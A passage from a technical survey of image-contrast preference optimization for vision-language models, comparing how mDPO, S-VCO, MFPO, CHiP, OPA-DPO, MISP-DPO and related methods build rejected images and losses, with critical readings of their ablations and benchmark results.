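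GPT-4o then turns the short captions into training text by writing a natural question that both captions could answer and rephrasing the captions while keeping their contrast. For example, from two captions about a woman sweeping the floor, one with blonde hair and one with black, it produces a question about her hair and clothes and two answers that differ only in hair color.

The finished dataset has 11,149 pairs:

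- 7,189 with a replaced object or attribute;
- 919 with a changed number of objects;
- 3,041 with changed positions.

That is about one in eight of the original object and attribute pairs and one in eleven of the count pairs. Wu and colleagues randomly sampled the left-right flips, which involve no synthetic image, instead of filtering them.

To test the processing, Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B with their own loss on MVC and on an equally large random sample of the unprocessed pairs. Across their benchmarks, the average improvement over the original model was 8.59% with MVC and 6.83% with the unprocessed pairs. Both the images and the texts differ between the two datasets, so the comparison cannot show how much the filter contributed. They also selected each model's best checkpoint by its average on these benchmarks, which tends to inflate all the scores.

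Replacing the usual preference data from the Silkie project with MVC raised mDPO's average improvement from 1.88% to 4.67% on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B but lowered it from 2.34% to 1.43% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Text DPO gained more on the same two models, going from −0.11% to 4.70% and from 0.82% to 7.54%. Text DPO does not contrast images, so much of MVC's value must come from its answers, which differ in a visible detail, whereas the answers in ordinary preference pairs often differ in style.

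Because the filter requires low DINOv2 similarity, it discards pairs in which the editor failed, but probably also pairs in which the editor made a small change correctly, such as giving the dog a blue collar instead of a red one. Telling these cases apart requires checking the particular detail.

### An editing pipeline with a check at the end

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* describes a pipeline that includes such a check, along with a training method called IC-VCO, which shows the model both images together. The pipeline starts from the roughly 21,400 examples of Liu and colleagues, each with an image, a question, a correct answer and a wrong one. It processes each example in four steps.

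**Planning.** A vision-language model, QwenVL-Plus, receives the whole example and writes an editing instruction. If the wrong answer contains a specific error, the model writes an edit that would make the error true. For example, if the wrong answer is "A brown cat is lying on the sofa", the instruction is to replace the dog in the image with a cat. If the wrong answer has no error that an editor could draw, the model picks a detail from the correct answer, such as the dog's color, and writes an edit that contradicts it. The first approach produced 15,738 of the final examples and the second produced 3,715. The instruction must not call for changes to the background, structure or overall style.

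**Rewriting.** The same model changes the correct answer just enough to fit the edited image. The old wrong answer is unsuitable because it may contain other errors. The rewritten answer keeps the length, structure and tone of the original, so the model cannot use these to choose between the two. The pipeline also records which tokens changed so that the text loss can focus on them.

**Editing.** Qwen-Image-Edit carries out the instruction on a square image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The pipeline scales the photograph to fit without distorting it, fills the margins with white, and removes them after the edit. Unedited parts stay aligned with the original pixel by pixel.

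**Checking.** QwenVL-Plus examines the edited image, discards failed edits and images with unintended changes, and corrects small mismatches in the rewritten answer.

This yields 19,453 examples, the 91% of the originals that passed the model's own check. Because the same model planned the edits, its check may miss errors it made in planning them. Editing takes 14 seconds per image on one Nvidia H20 GPU, so 21,400 edits need about 83 hours of GPU time, not counting the calls to QwenVL-Plus for the other steps.

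The edited images are much closer to the originals than synthetic ones are, with a mean CLIP similarity of 94.72 out of 100, against 72.88. A high score doesn't show that an edit worked, since a failed edit that left the photograph unchanged would score 100. The edited pairs are also harder to learn, as expected of hard negatives. During training, the model ranked the two answers correctly less often with them than with synthetic pairs.

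Of the edits, 10,632 change attributes and 7,993 change whether something is present, but only 828 change relations between objects. Relations are harder to edit because moving a dog from the sofa to the floor, for example, requires redrawing both places, while replacing the dog takes only a simple instruction.

### What other methods gained from edited images

The same work trained two base models with each of six methods, on synthetic pairs and then on edited ones. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks, including HallusionBench and AMBER's yes/no questions. V-DPO, a 2024 method, builds image guidance into the loss, and S-VCO is Wu and colleagues' method.

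| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic → edited | Gain | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic → edited | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text DPO | 60.32 → 60.40 | 0.08 | 64.97 → 66.08 | 1.11 |
| mDPO | 61.64 → 62.02 | 0.38 | 65.70 → 66.24 | 0.54 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 → 60.38 | 0.23 | 65.08 → 66.31 | 1.23 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 → 61.41 | 0.60 | 66.00 → 66.34 | 0.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 → 62.11 | 0.61 | 65.88 → 66.13 | 0.25 |
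| IC-VCO | 62.83 → 63.35 | 0.52 | 66.26 → 66.82 | 0.56 |

All twelve gains are positive, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but most are around half a point. The images account for only part of these gains, because the edited data also came with rewritten answers and a record of the changed tokens, which all six methods used. Without that record, IC-VCO scored 63.10 on edited data, losing about half of its 0.52-point gain over synthetic data.

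The two largest gains, for text DPO and V-DPO on LLaVA-OneVision, come entirely from HallusionBench. Text DPO's average over the three HallusionBench figures rose from 40.2 to 46.1, while its scores on the other four benchmarks fell slightly on balance. Because HallusionBench includes control pairs, these gains are a good sign that the models are using the image. Text DPO's gain also suggests that a model can benefit from hard pairs without an image-contrast term, provided it trains on both images, each with its own correct answer, as text DPO did.

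The separate AMBER scores are less even than the averages. The object-existence score rose in all twelve comparisons, for example from 88.4 to 92.6 for mDPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. The relation score fell in nine of the twelve, for example from 75.6 to 70.5 for IC-VCO on the same model. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* suggests that IC-VCO's relation scores are weak partly because relation edits are scarce. This makes sense, but scarcity cannot explain the attribute scores. More than half of the edits change attributes, yet on LLaVA-OneVision the attribute score fell for all six methods, by up to 2 points.

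### Choosing a method

None of these tests compares all the methods under the same loss, so the choice depends partly on judgment. Small crops are a sensible default for a first run with the basic loss, because they take almost no effort to make and did best in the test by Wang and colleagues. Edited images are worth the extra effort when the answers depend on small details and a gain of half a point matters. With any method, it is worth checking about a hundred pairs by hand to see how often the answer is still true of the rejected image.

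| Rejected image | In the dog example | Cost | Main weakness | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A black rectangle | None | One rule separates all pairs | As a baseline; not with a loss that needs an answer for the rejected image |
| Random | A street with a bus | None | The kind of scene gives it away; short answers may stay true | Only as a baseline |
| Small crop | A cushion and part of a paw | None | The dog may still be visible | First runs with the basic loss, especially on long descriptions |
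| Mirror image | The dog facing the other way | None | Most answers stay true | Answers about left and right |
| Noise | The dog under heavy grain | None | Too little leaves the answer true; too much hides the scene | A cheap alternative to crops |
| CLIP neighbor | Another pet on another sofa | One encoder pass per image | It may be another brown dog | Large datasets, with a check that the answer is false |
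| Synthesis from an altered caption | A cat on a new sofa in a new room | One generated image per example | Style and background change too | Details that no image in the dataset shows |
| Local edit | The same sofa with a cat on it | About 14 seconds of GPU time per image, plus planning and checking | Failed edits, visible traces, few relations | Final runs where small details matter |

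## Variants that change the number, weight or level of the contrast

mDPO compares whole answers, uses one rejected image per example and gives the comparison the same weight as text DPO. Later methods change one or more of these choices, but the winning side still has the true image or, in one method, an enhanced copy of it. Their headline scores are hard to compare, because the papers differ in base model, training data and settings. An ablation within a single paper is better evidence, since it switches off one part and leaves the rest alone.

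### Training on the contrast alone

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, dropped both text DPO and the anchor. Their method, Image-DPO, keeps the question and answer fixed and changes only the image, so it needs no wrong answers. Given a photograph, a vision-language model chooses an image generator or editor and writes an instruction for it. The tool produces a new image, and the same model writes a question and answer about it. The rejected images are copies of this new image that have been blurred, pixelated or edited to change their content, and each answer is paired with several of them. Since the model writes its own answers, training can reinforce its mistakes.

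The published loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,x)} - \alpha\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. mDPO's term has the logarithms of these two ratios, and this one has the ratios themselves. The missing logarithm may be a misprint, because Luo and colleagues derive their loss from DPO's reward, which contains one. Anyone implementing the method should settle the point first, because the two versions behave differently. In the worked example for the basic loss, one bad outcome lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 4 under the true image and by 12 under the rejected one, and mDPO's term still gave it a margin of 0.8. The plain ratios are then 0.018 and almost 0, so with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the margin is only 0.002. Without the logarithm,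 the loss does part of the anchor's work. It is also less stable, since an answer that gains 10 in log-probability has a ratio of about 22,000.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on ViLP, their own benchmark of 300 questions with three images each. One image matches the answer a reader would guess from the text alone, such as a spherical soccer ball. The other two call for unlikely answers, such as a torus-shaped ball. Each question follows a statement that hints at the usual answer. On the 600 images with unlikely answers, people were right 98% of the time, and GPT-4o was never right when it wasn't shown the images.

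LLaVA-1.5-7B got 29.7% of these right before training, 31.3% after text DPO on data from the same pipeline, and 34.2% after Image-DPO. Image-DPO also raised its accuracy on the usual images from 71.3% to 75.0%, so the model did not simply learn to give odd answers.

In this ablation, Luo and colleagues tested whether the model gained from the comparison between images or just from seeing damaged ones. They ran text DPO again on images corrupted in the same way, and the model reached 31.0%, which was 3.2 points lower than with the image comparison. This suggests that the comparison helped. However, the control is at a disadvantage because it trains the model to prefer one answer to another even when a blurred picture supports neither. The 3.2-point gap is also only 19 questions out of 600, and each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

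The largest gain in the paper, from 8.7% to 20.8% for Cambrian-8B, is harder to interpret because it may come partly from shorter answers rather than better use of the image. In 62% of cases before training, the model did not answer in one word as instructed, and many of those answers were right in substance.

*PaMi-VDPO* (2025) applies the same idea to video. It takes a clip and its answer from an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and alters the clip to make the rejected video, so again nobody has to collect wrong answers.

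### Guidance from the no-image probability

*V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses both wrong answers and rejected images, but in separate examples. One dataset pairs an image with two answers, and its basic loss is text DPO. The other pairs one answer with two images, and its basic loss has the same formula as mDPO's image-contrast term. An automatic pipeline creates the rejected images, using language models to plan a change to the picture and the image generator Stable Diffusion to make it.

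V-DPO's new element is a form of classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. It exaggerates whatever the image contributes to the answer's probability:

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid m,x) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \gamma\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid m,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big) + \text{constant}$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary model, and a larger $\gamma$ increases the image's influence. Suppose two answers both have a log-probability of −4 when the model has the image. Without the image, the first has −6 and the second −2, so the image makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. With $\gamma$ at 2, the guided values before normalization are −2 and −6, so the first answer becomes more likely than the second.

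Xie and colleagues build this guidance into the reward that DPO maximizes. Their reason comes from a measurement much like the first section's split into a text part and an image part. They recorded how strongly a model preferred accurate answers to hallucinated ones, with and without the image. Before preference training, the two distributions had the same shape, which suggests that the model's preferences depended mostly on the text.

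Xie and colleagues report that V-DPO does especially well on image pairs, although one would expect the guidance to help most with text pairs. In an image pair, the answer is the same on both sides, so its no-image log-probability cancels. Leaving normalizing sums aside, the guidance then only multiplies the gap between the answer's log-probabilities under the two images by $\gamma$, much as a larger $\beta$ would. The way they build the guidance into training may therefore matter more than this argument allows.

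Later tests by other groups found little benefit from V-DPO. Luo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with V-DPO's public code and data, and its accuracy on the unlikely ViLP images went from 29.7% to 29.5%. In the previous section's comparison of six methods on synthetic and edited images, the scores for V-DPO and text DPO never differed by more than a quarter of a point.

### Noise only where the answer points

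mDPO's crop can remove any part of the picture. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, damage only the parts that the answer mentions. Their method, MFPO, started from a finding about LLaVA-v1.5 after text preference training. On a sample of 100 images, the model's performance dropped by only 9% when they buried the pictures in heavy noise.

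To make a rejected image, a program first links the words of the correct answer by position and meaning and ranks them in the way that a search engine ranks web pages. The top few become keywords. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images, then finds the region for each keyword, and the program mixes that region $R$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$R' = \sqrt{a}\,R + \sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon$$

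A smaller $a$ means more noise. For "A brown dog is lying on the sofa", noise would probably hide the dog and the sofa and leave the rest of the room clear. If SAM finds no region, the noise covers the whole image. Jiang and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found that 86% of the keywords named important objects. In another 100 examples, SAM found the right region more than 90% of the time.

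MFPO uses the same loss as mDPO, with three equally weighted terms. Its "margin loss" is mDPO's anchor under another name, and the best setting is again zero. MFPO therefore changes only the rejected image and the order of training, which moves from examples where the model's predictions are certain to examples where they are not. The table shows the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B when Jiang and colleagues changed one part at a time.

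| Version of MFPO | Object HalBench responses with an invented object (%) | MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.4 | 2.69 |
| Noise on a random 20% of the image | 16.5 | 2.45 |
| Noise on the whole image | 21.7 | 2.56 |
| No image-contrast term | 21.9 | 2.46 |
| No text DPO | 24.4 | 2.34 |
| No anchor | 16.9 | 2.61 |
| All examples at once | 16.0 | 2.53 |

On Object HalBench, an image-contrast term with noise over the whole image barely changed the hallucination rate, which was 21.7% with the term and 21.9% without it. Adding noise to only a random fifth of the image lowered the rate to 16.5%, and adding it to only the keywords' regions lowered it to 13.4%. With 300 responses, the 3.1-point difference between random and keyword regions is about one standard error, while the 8.3-point difference between the whole image and keyword regions is nearly three. The evidence is therefore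 fairly good that the damage should be local, but much weaker that it has to target the right objects. Random patches would make keyword ranking and segmentation unnecessary, although they had the lowest MMHalBench score of the three kinds of noise.

The relative weights of the terms mattered less. The rate was 13.9% when the image-contrast term had five times the weight of the others, and 15.6% when the text DPO term did.

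Jiang and colleagues also trained mDPO on the same preference data, from the RLHF-V project, and 29.3% of its responses had an invented object. MFPO uses the same loss, but its images can't account for the whole difference of 16 points. When MFPO used noise over the whole image, its rejected image was no more precise than a crop, yet the rate was still only 21.7%. Something else in the setup must have helped, and the training order explains only part of that improvement.

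*ADAPT* (2026) changes the images on both sides of the comparison. It uses the model's attention to find the important parts of the image and makes an enhanced copy, which it pairs with the factual answer on the winning side. The losing side has a noisy image. A model trained on enhanced images may gain less on ordinary ones, but *ADAPT* also enhances images at inference, which should reduce the mismatch.

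### Finer comparisons of the text

Most of what Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, add to the basic loss concerns the text. They keep text DPO and the image-contrast term at full weight, leave out the anchor, and add two terms that work below the level of the whole answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{segment}} + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{token}}$$

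The segment term is text DPO with a different way of scoring an answer. It gives extra weight to the set $y_c$ of tokens that differ between the correct and the wrong answer:

$$\log \pi^{\mathrm{seg}}(y \mid m,x) = \frac{1}{|y| + \kappa |y_c|}\Big(\sum_{t \in y} \log \pi(y_t \mid m,x,y_{<t}) + \kappa \sum_{t \in y_c} \log \pi(y_t \mid m,x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

When $\kappa$ is 4, for example, a changed word counts five times as much as an unchanged one. Dividing by the weighted length keeps long answers from scoring differently just because they are long.

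The token term uses $D(y)$, which adds up the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model at every token of an answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{token}} = \mathrm{sg}\big[\beta D(y_w)\big] - \beta D(y_l)$$

The sg operator blocks the gradient, so only the wrong answer's part affects training. If minimized as written, the loss pushes the model away from the reference model on the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.1 for both models and $\lambda$ to 3 for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

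On that model, 11.0% of Object HalBench responses contained an invented object after training with text DPO alone. The rate fell to 9.8% with the image-contrast term added, 9.2% with the two finer text terms added, and 4.9% with all three. The image contrast therefore lowered the rate by 1.3 points when added to plain text DPO and by 4.3 points when added to the finer text terms. The terms seem to strengthen each other, as in mDPO, but the 3-point difference between these reductions is no larger than its standard error. The 4.3-point reduction is about two standard errors, which makes it better evidence that the image contrast itself helps.

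Object coverage on AMBER was also lower with CHiP (57.8%) than with text DPO (61.0%). The hallucination rate fell much more, from 38.9% to 24.5%, so listing fewer objects is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Fu and colleagues also trained CHiP with five kinds of rejected image. The Object HalBench rate was 4.9% with noise over the whole picture, 5.8% with crops, 7.8% with rotated images, 9.4% with black images and 10.9% with random photographs. It was 9.2% without any image-contrast term. Black and random images did not help, so a developer with no better option could leave out the term and save computation. Rotated images lowered the rate, which is odd because turning a photograph by 10 to 80 degrees leaves most answers true.

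The good result for noise seems to contradict MFPO, in which noise over the whole image was hardly better than no image contrast. Both groups used preference data from RLHF-V, and both found that 500 steps of noise worked best. But the amount of noise also depends on how much each step adds. On a common 1,000-step schedule, 500 steps would leave only about 28% of the picture's contrast, while a gentler schedule would leave the scene easy to recognize. The two groups also used different versions of LLaVA and different text losses, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. Anyone who copies either recipe should also copy its noise schedule and look at a few of the noised images.

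### Weighting the sentences of an answer

CHiP's extra weight for changed words applies only to the comparison of two answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, whose method is OPA-DPO, carries the idea over to the comparison of two images. Each example has two correct answers, one from the dataset and one that GPT-4V made by correcting the model's own answer. GPT-4V also marks whether a faulty sentence came from misreading the image or from a mistake in language. For the corrected answer, the image-contrast term then uses a weighted implicit reward:

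$$\hat r^{\,\mathrm{img}}_\theta(m,x,y) = \beta \sum_t w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid m,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid m,x,y_{<t})}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the same for all tokens of a sentence and is meant to concentrate the contrast on sentences where the model had misread the image. A second, unweighted image-contrast term uses the answer from the dataset. Both terms use the same rejected image, the partly masked copy.

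The ablation removed both these weights and similar ones in the text loss, so it does not isolate the effect of either set. Without any sentence weights, the AMBER hallucination rate rose from 11.6% to 12.6% for the 7B model and from 12.8% to 14.6% for the 13B model. Object coverage fell by 1.7 points for the 7B model and rose by half a point for the 13B model. These effects are small, given that the method needs GPT-4V to mark every sentence.

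In OPA-DPO, the supervised fine-tuning before preference training had a larger effect than the image-contrast terms. Without it, the hallucination rate was 22.6% at 7B and 27.5% at 13B, about twice the rate of the full method. Removing the image-contrast terms raised the rate by only about 4 points, as an earlier section showed. Fine-tuning alone was not enough either, leaving the rates at 23.2% and 21.4%.

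The paper's explanation is that DPO learns little from answers that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a correct answer from −200 to −180. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the answer's implicit reward is already 2, and if the wrong answer's probability has not changed, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Yet the model is still very unlikely to write the correct answer. Supervised training on the corrected answers makes them more probable before preference training starts. Presumably the same holds for the image-contrast term, which can also reach a wide margin on an answer that the model would never give, but the paper did not test this separately.

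### Several rejected images at once

With a single rejected image, the model learns to notice a single kind of difference. If the true image shows a red apple and the rejected one a green apple, the pair teaches nothing about pears. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore compare the true image with three others at once. Their method, MISP-DPO, replaces the Bradley-Terry model with the Plackett-Luce model, in which the chance that one option beats all the rest is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum over all options. For rejected images $m_1, \dots, m_N$, the loss becomes

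$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{multi}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a_i}\Big), \qquad a_i = \hat r_\theta(m_i,x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m_w,x,y_w)$$

With one rejected image, this expression is mDPO's image-contrast term. The paper prints it without the leading minus sign, so anyone who implements it as printed has to maximize it. Li and colleagues add text DPO with equal weight and use no anchor.

The gradient weights each rejected image in proportion to $e^{a_i}$, so the images that the model separates least well from the true one get the most weight. If the margins for three images are 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the weight are 9%, 24% and 67%. Three separate copies of mDPO's term would give fairly similar shares of 13%, 30% and 56%. Most of any benefit should therefore come from the extra images, and summing separate mDPO terms might work about as well, though Li and colleagues did not compare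 the two.

The three images come from COCO, a large public collection of photographs. CLIP turns each image and the question into vectors. The program combines each image's vector with the question's, then takes the difference between the result for the true image and the result for each candidate. It passes these differences through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents its input with a few active units and then rebuilds the input from them. A candidate scores well if its difference is hard to rebuild and activates the units strongly. The program picks images one at a time, adding a bonus for candidates unlike those it has already picked.

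This selection favors large and unusual differences, so the chosen images need not be hard negatives. It also ignores the correct answer, so it does not check that the answer is false for the chosen images. In one of the paper's examples, the true image shows a fruit cake, and some of the chosen photographs also contain a cake, though less prominently. The term "importance sampling" also needs a caveat, because the formula divides each image's contribution by the probability of drawing it, but a program that always takes the best-scoring image does not draw at random. The paper does not define that probability for its selection.

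The cleanest ablation compares three selected images with three random ones from the same collection. Each table cell gives HallusionBench accuracy first and MMHalBench hallucination rate second, both in percent.

| Model | Text DPO | Three random images | Three selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.6 / 37.5 | 55.9 / 36.5 | 57.5 / 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.9 / 11.5 | 70.2 / 16.7 | 71.2 / 11.5 |
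| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.2 / 18.8 | 65.0 / 16.7 | 65.5 / 13.5 |

Three random images were about as good as none, which matches what Fu and colleagues found for a single random image. Selection then improved both figures on all three models, but only slightly, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on HallusionBench and three to five questions on MMHalBench.

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 30% over the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, makes the method look stronger than this, but text DPO accounts for 21% by the same measure. The average for the smaller Qwen model includes a benchmark on which the original score was −0.1, and a percentage improvement on such a score means very little.

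It is less clear how many rejected images to use. Li and colleagues found that three did better than one or two, and that accuracy on HallusionBench fell with five. Their comparison with mDPO doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images, because they ran mDPO with the settings from its own paper, and these differ in other ways too, including a $\beta$ of 0.1 where MISP-DPO uses 0.5. A developer with one well-made rejected image per example has little reason yet to add two more.

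### The variants side by side

| Method | Rejected image | Rejected images per comparison | Level of comparison | Other terms and stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-DPO | The true image after changes by Stable Diffusion | 1 | Whole answer | Visual guidance; separate examples with two answers |
| Image-DPO | Blurred, pixelated or edited copies | 1, with several comparisons per answer | Whole answer | None |
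| MFPO | Noise on the regions that the answer's keywords name | 1 | Whole answer | Text DPO and an anchor; training from easy to hard |
| CHiP | Noise over the whole image | 1 | Whole answer for images; answer, segment and token for text | Text DPO, segment term and token term |
| OPA-DPO | 30% of pixels masked | 1 | Whole answer, with sentence weights for the corrected one | Text DPO and an anchor; supervised fine-tuning first |
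| MISP-DPO | Selected COCO photographs | 3 | Whole answer | Text DPO |

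## Letting each image be the true one once

In mDPO and the variants above, the altered or substituted image is always the rejected one. Wu and colleagues object that a model can learn these fixed roles without learning what the answer describes. It can widen the margin on every training pair by lowering the probability of any answer when it detects traces of editing. Their method, Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization (S-VCO), therefore gives the second image its own correct answer and trains on both, so that each image is the preferred one once.

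### Why one direction allows a shortcut

Take the photograph of the dog on the sofa and an edited copy with a cat in its place. Call the photograph $m_1$ and its answer, "A brown dog is lying on the sofa", $y_1$. The edited copy is $m_2$, and its answer $y_2$ has "cat" instead of "dog". Such a symmetric pair allows the basic image-contrast term to be used twice:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_1,x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(m_2,x,y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_2,x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(m_1,x,y_2)\big)$$

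Suppose a model has learned only to lower the log-probability of every answer by 10 when the image looks edited. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its margin is 1 for the dog answer and −1 for the cat answer. A model that recognizes the animal and lowers only the wrong answer's log-probability by 10 has a margin of 1 for both.

| What the model has learned | Loss for the dog answer | Loss for the cat answer | Sum |
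|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| To distrust edited images | 0.313 | 1.313 | 1.627 |
| To recognize the animal | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.627 |

The two trained models are equally good when judged on the dog answer alone. When judged on both directions, a model that distrusts edited images does worse than one that has learned nothing. The same holds for any rule that treats the two answers alike, because its margins are $M$ and $-M$, and the total loss, $\log(1+e^{-M}) + \log(1+e^{M})$, is smallest when $M$ is zero.

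The sum of the two margins shows what the model has to learn instead:

$$\hat r_\theta(m_1,x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(m_2,x,y_1) + \hat r_\theta(m_2,x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(m_1,x,y_2)$$

Each image and each answer appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Any amount that the model adds to the reward because of the image alone, or because of the answer alone, therefore cancels. What remains depends on which answer goes with which image. (Grouping the same four rewards by image gives two ordinary comparisons between answers, and SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains on those.)

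A developer can get symmetry without a new loss by splitting each symmetric pair into two examples and running mDPO on both, so that each image is the true one once. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* split the pairs this way for mDPO, text DPO and V-DPO in the comparison of six methods described earlier. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for training models to respond safely, applies the same principle to a different shortcut. If safe images always won, a model could learn to favor anything that looks harmless, so the winning image is the one that fits the fixed answer, whether or not the image is safe.

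### The attend and reject terms

S-VCO also changes the comparison itself. Between the two images it places a third case, in which the model has the question but no image. The implicit reward for this case is

$$\hat r_\theta(\varnothing,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The attend term compares the answer under its matching image with the same answer given no image, and the reject term compares the answer given no image with the answer under the contradicting image:

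$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m_1,y_1) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_1,x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(\varnothing,x,y_1)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m_2,y_1) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(\varnothing,x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(m_2,x,y_1)\big)$$

The full loss adds the same two terms for the other answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{S\text{-}VCO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m_1,y_1) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m_2,y_1) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m_2,y_2) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m_1,y_2)$$

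The loss contains neither text DPO nor an anchor. For each pair, the trained model scores six combinations of input and answer, two more than the basic term requires when applied in both directions. The two extra combinations take little compute because they include no image.

The attend term is a response to the earlier perplexity test, in which the caption about the dog was most probable when the model had no image. But like mDPO's term, it measures only the change from the reference model, so it can fall while the caption is still more probable without the photograph than with it.

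Wu and colleagues allow a separate $\beta$ for each term but set both to 0.1. Because the values are equal, adding the two margins cancels the no-image reward and leaves the basic image-contrast margin. Each margin goes through its own log-sigmoid, however, so the losses do not add up in the same way. For a given sum of margins, the total loss is lowest when the two margins are equal, so a large reject margin cannot fully make up for a poor attend margin.

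Suppose training has changed the log-probability of the dog answer by +1 with the dog photograph, by +3 with no image, and by −9 with the cat picture. These changes are the log-ratios to the reference model.

| Term | Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic image contrast | 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Attend | 0.1 × (1 − 3) = −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
| Reject | 0.1 × (3 + 9) = 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.23 |

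The basic loss is low, although nine tenths of its margin comes from the cat picture. The attend loss is above its starting value of 0.693 because the answer's likelihood has risen more without an image than with the right one. Its weight is more than twice that of the reject term, so the next updates will mostly correct this.

However, the model can fix it either by making the answer more probable with the dog photograph, which is useful, or by making the answer less probable with no image, which is not. If the no-image log-ratio fell from +3 to −4 and the other two stayed the same, both margins would be 0.5. The sum of the two losses would fall from 1.061 to 0.948, the lowest value possible for this basic margin, yet the model would treat the two pictures exactly as before. How much the split helps therefore depends on how closely the no-image probability is tied to the others. It cannot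 move entirely freely, because they all depend on the same weights.

We know little about how much the split helps in practice. The nearest comparison is between S-VCO with one direction removed and mDPO, both trained on MVC, the filtered dataset of image pairs described earlier. One-direction S-VCO improved on the base model by an average of 5.98% and mDPO by 4.67%, but mDPO also has text DPO and an anchor, so the split is not the only difference.

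The attend and reject terms don't keep the correct answer from losing probability either, which is the anchor's job. Log-ratios of −10, −15 and −20 also give two margins of 0.5, although the correct answer is now about 22,000 times less probable under its own image. IC-VCO, the method in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, trains in both directions and keeps its anchors. Removing them lowered its average score from 63.35 to 61.15, a larger drop than from removing any other part. Anyone who trains with S-VCO should at least track the log-probabilities of both correct answers, and could add an anchor for each.

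### What the ablations found

Wu and colleagues ran their ablations on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B. The average gain in the table is the mean percentage improvement over the base model across nine results from eight benchmarks. MM-Vet has open-ended questions that require several skills, RealworldQA has questions about everyday scenes, and ScienceQA has school science questions.

| Training | Average gain (%) | MMHalBench hallucination rate (%) | RealworldQA | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
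|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46 | 57.5 | 41.01 | 74.77 |
| Full S-VCO on MVC | +8.59 | 35 | 58.2 | 44.04 | 73.87 |
| One direction only | +5.98 | 39 | 56.2 | 42.61 | 74.44 |
| Full S-VCO on unprocessed pairs | +6.83 | 35 | 58.8 | 40.55 | 73.87 |
| Supervised training on both image-answer pairs | −1.96 | 46 | 56.5 | 38.94 | 74.77 |

Removing the second direction lowered the overall result by 2.6 points. Roughly half of that comes from the two MMHalBench metrics, where the gap was 0.12 in the score and three or four questions in the hallucination rate. Both gaps are small for a test of 96 questions. The full loss did better on eight of the nine metrics, which is better evidence than the size of the drop. The exception was ScienceQA, where images matter little.

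This ablation does not show that the shortcut was the cause. Without the second direction, the model trains on half as many comparisons and never on the second answer, so it may just have learned less. A fairer control would keep one direction per pair but choose at random which image is the true one, which would remove the fixed roles without changing the number of comparisons. A direct test for the shortcut would be to check whether the one-direction model gives "There is a sofa" a lower probability when the sofa is in an edited picture. Wu and colleagues report neither test.

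The model trained on unprocessed pairs matched or beat the full version on five of the nine figures, but its MM-Vet score fell below the base model's.

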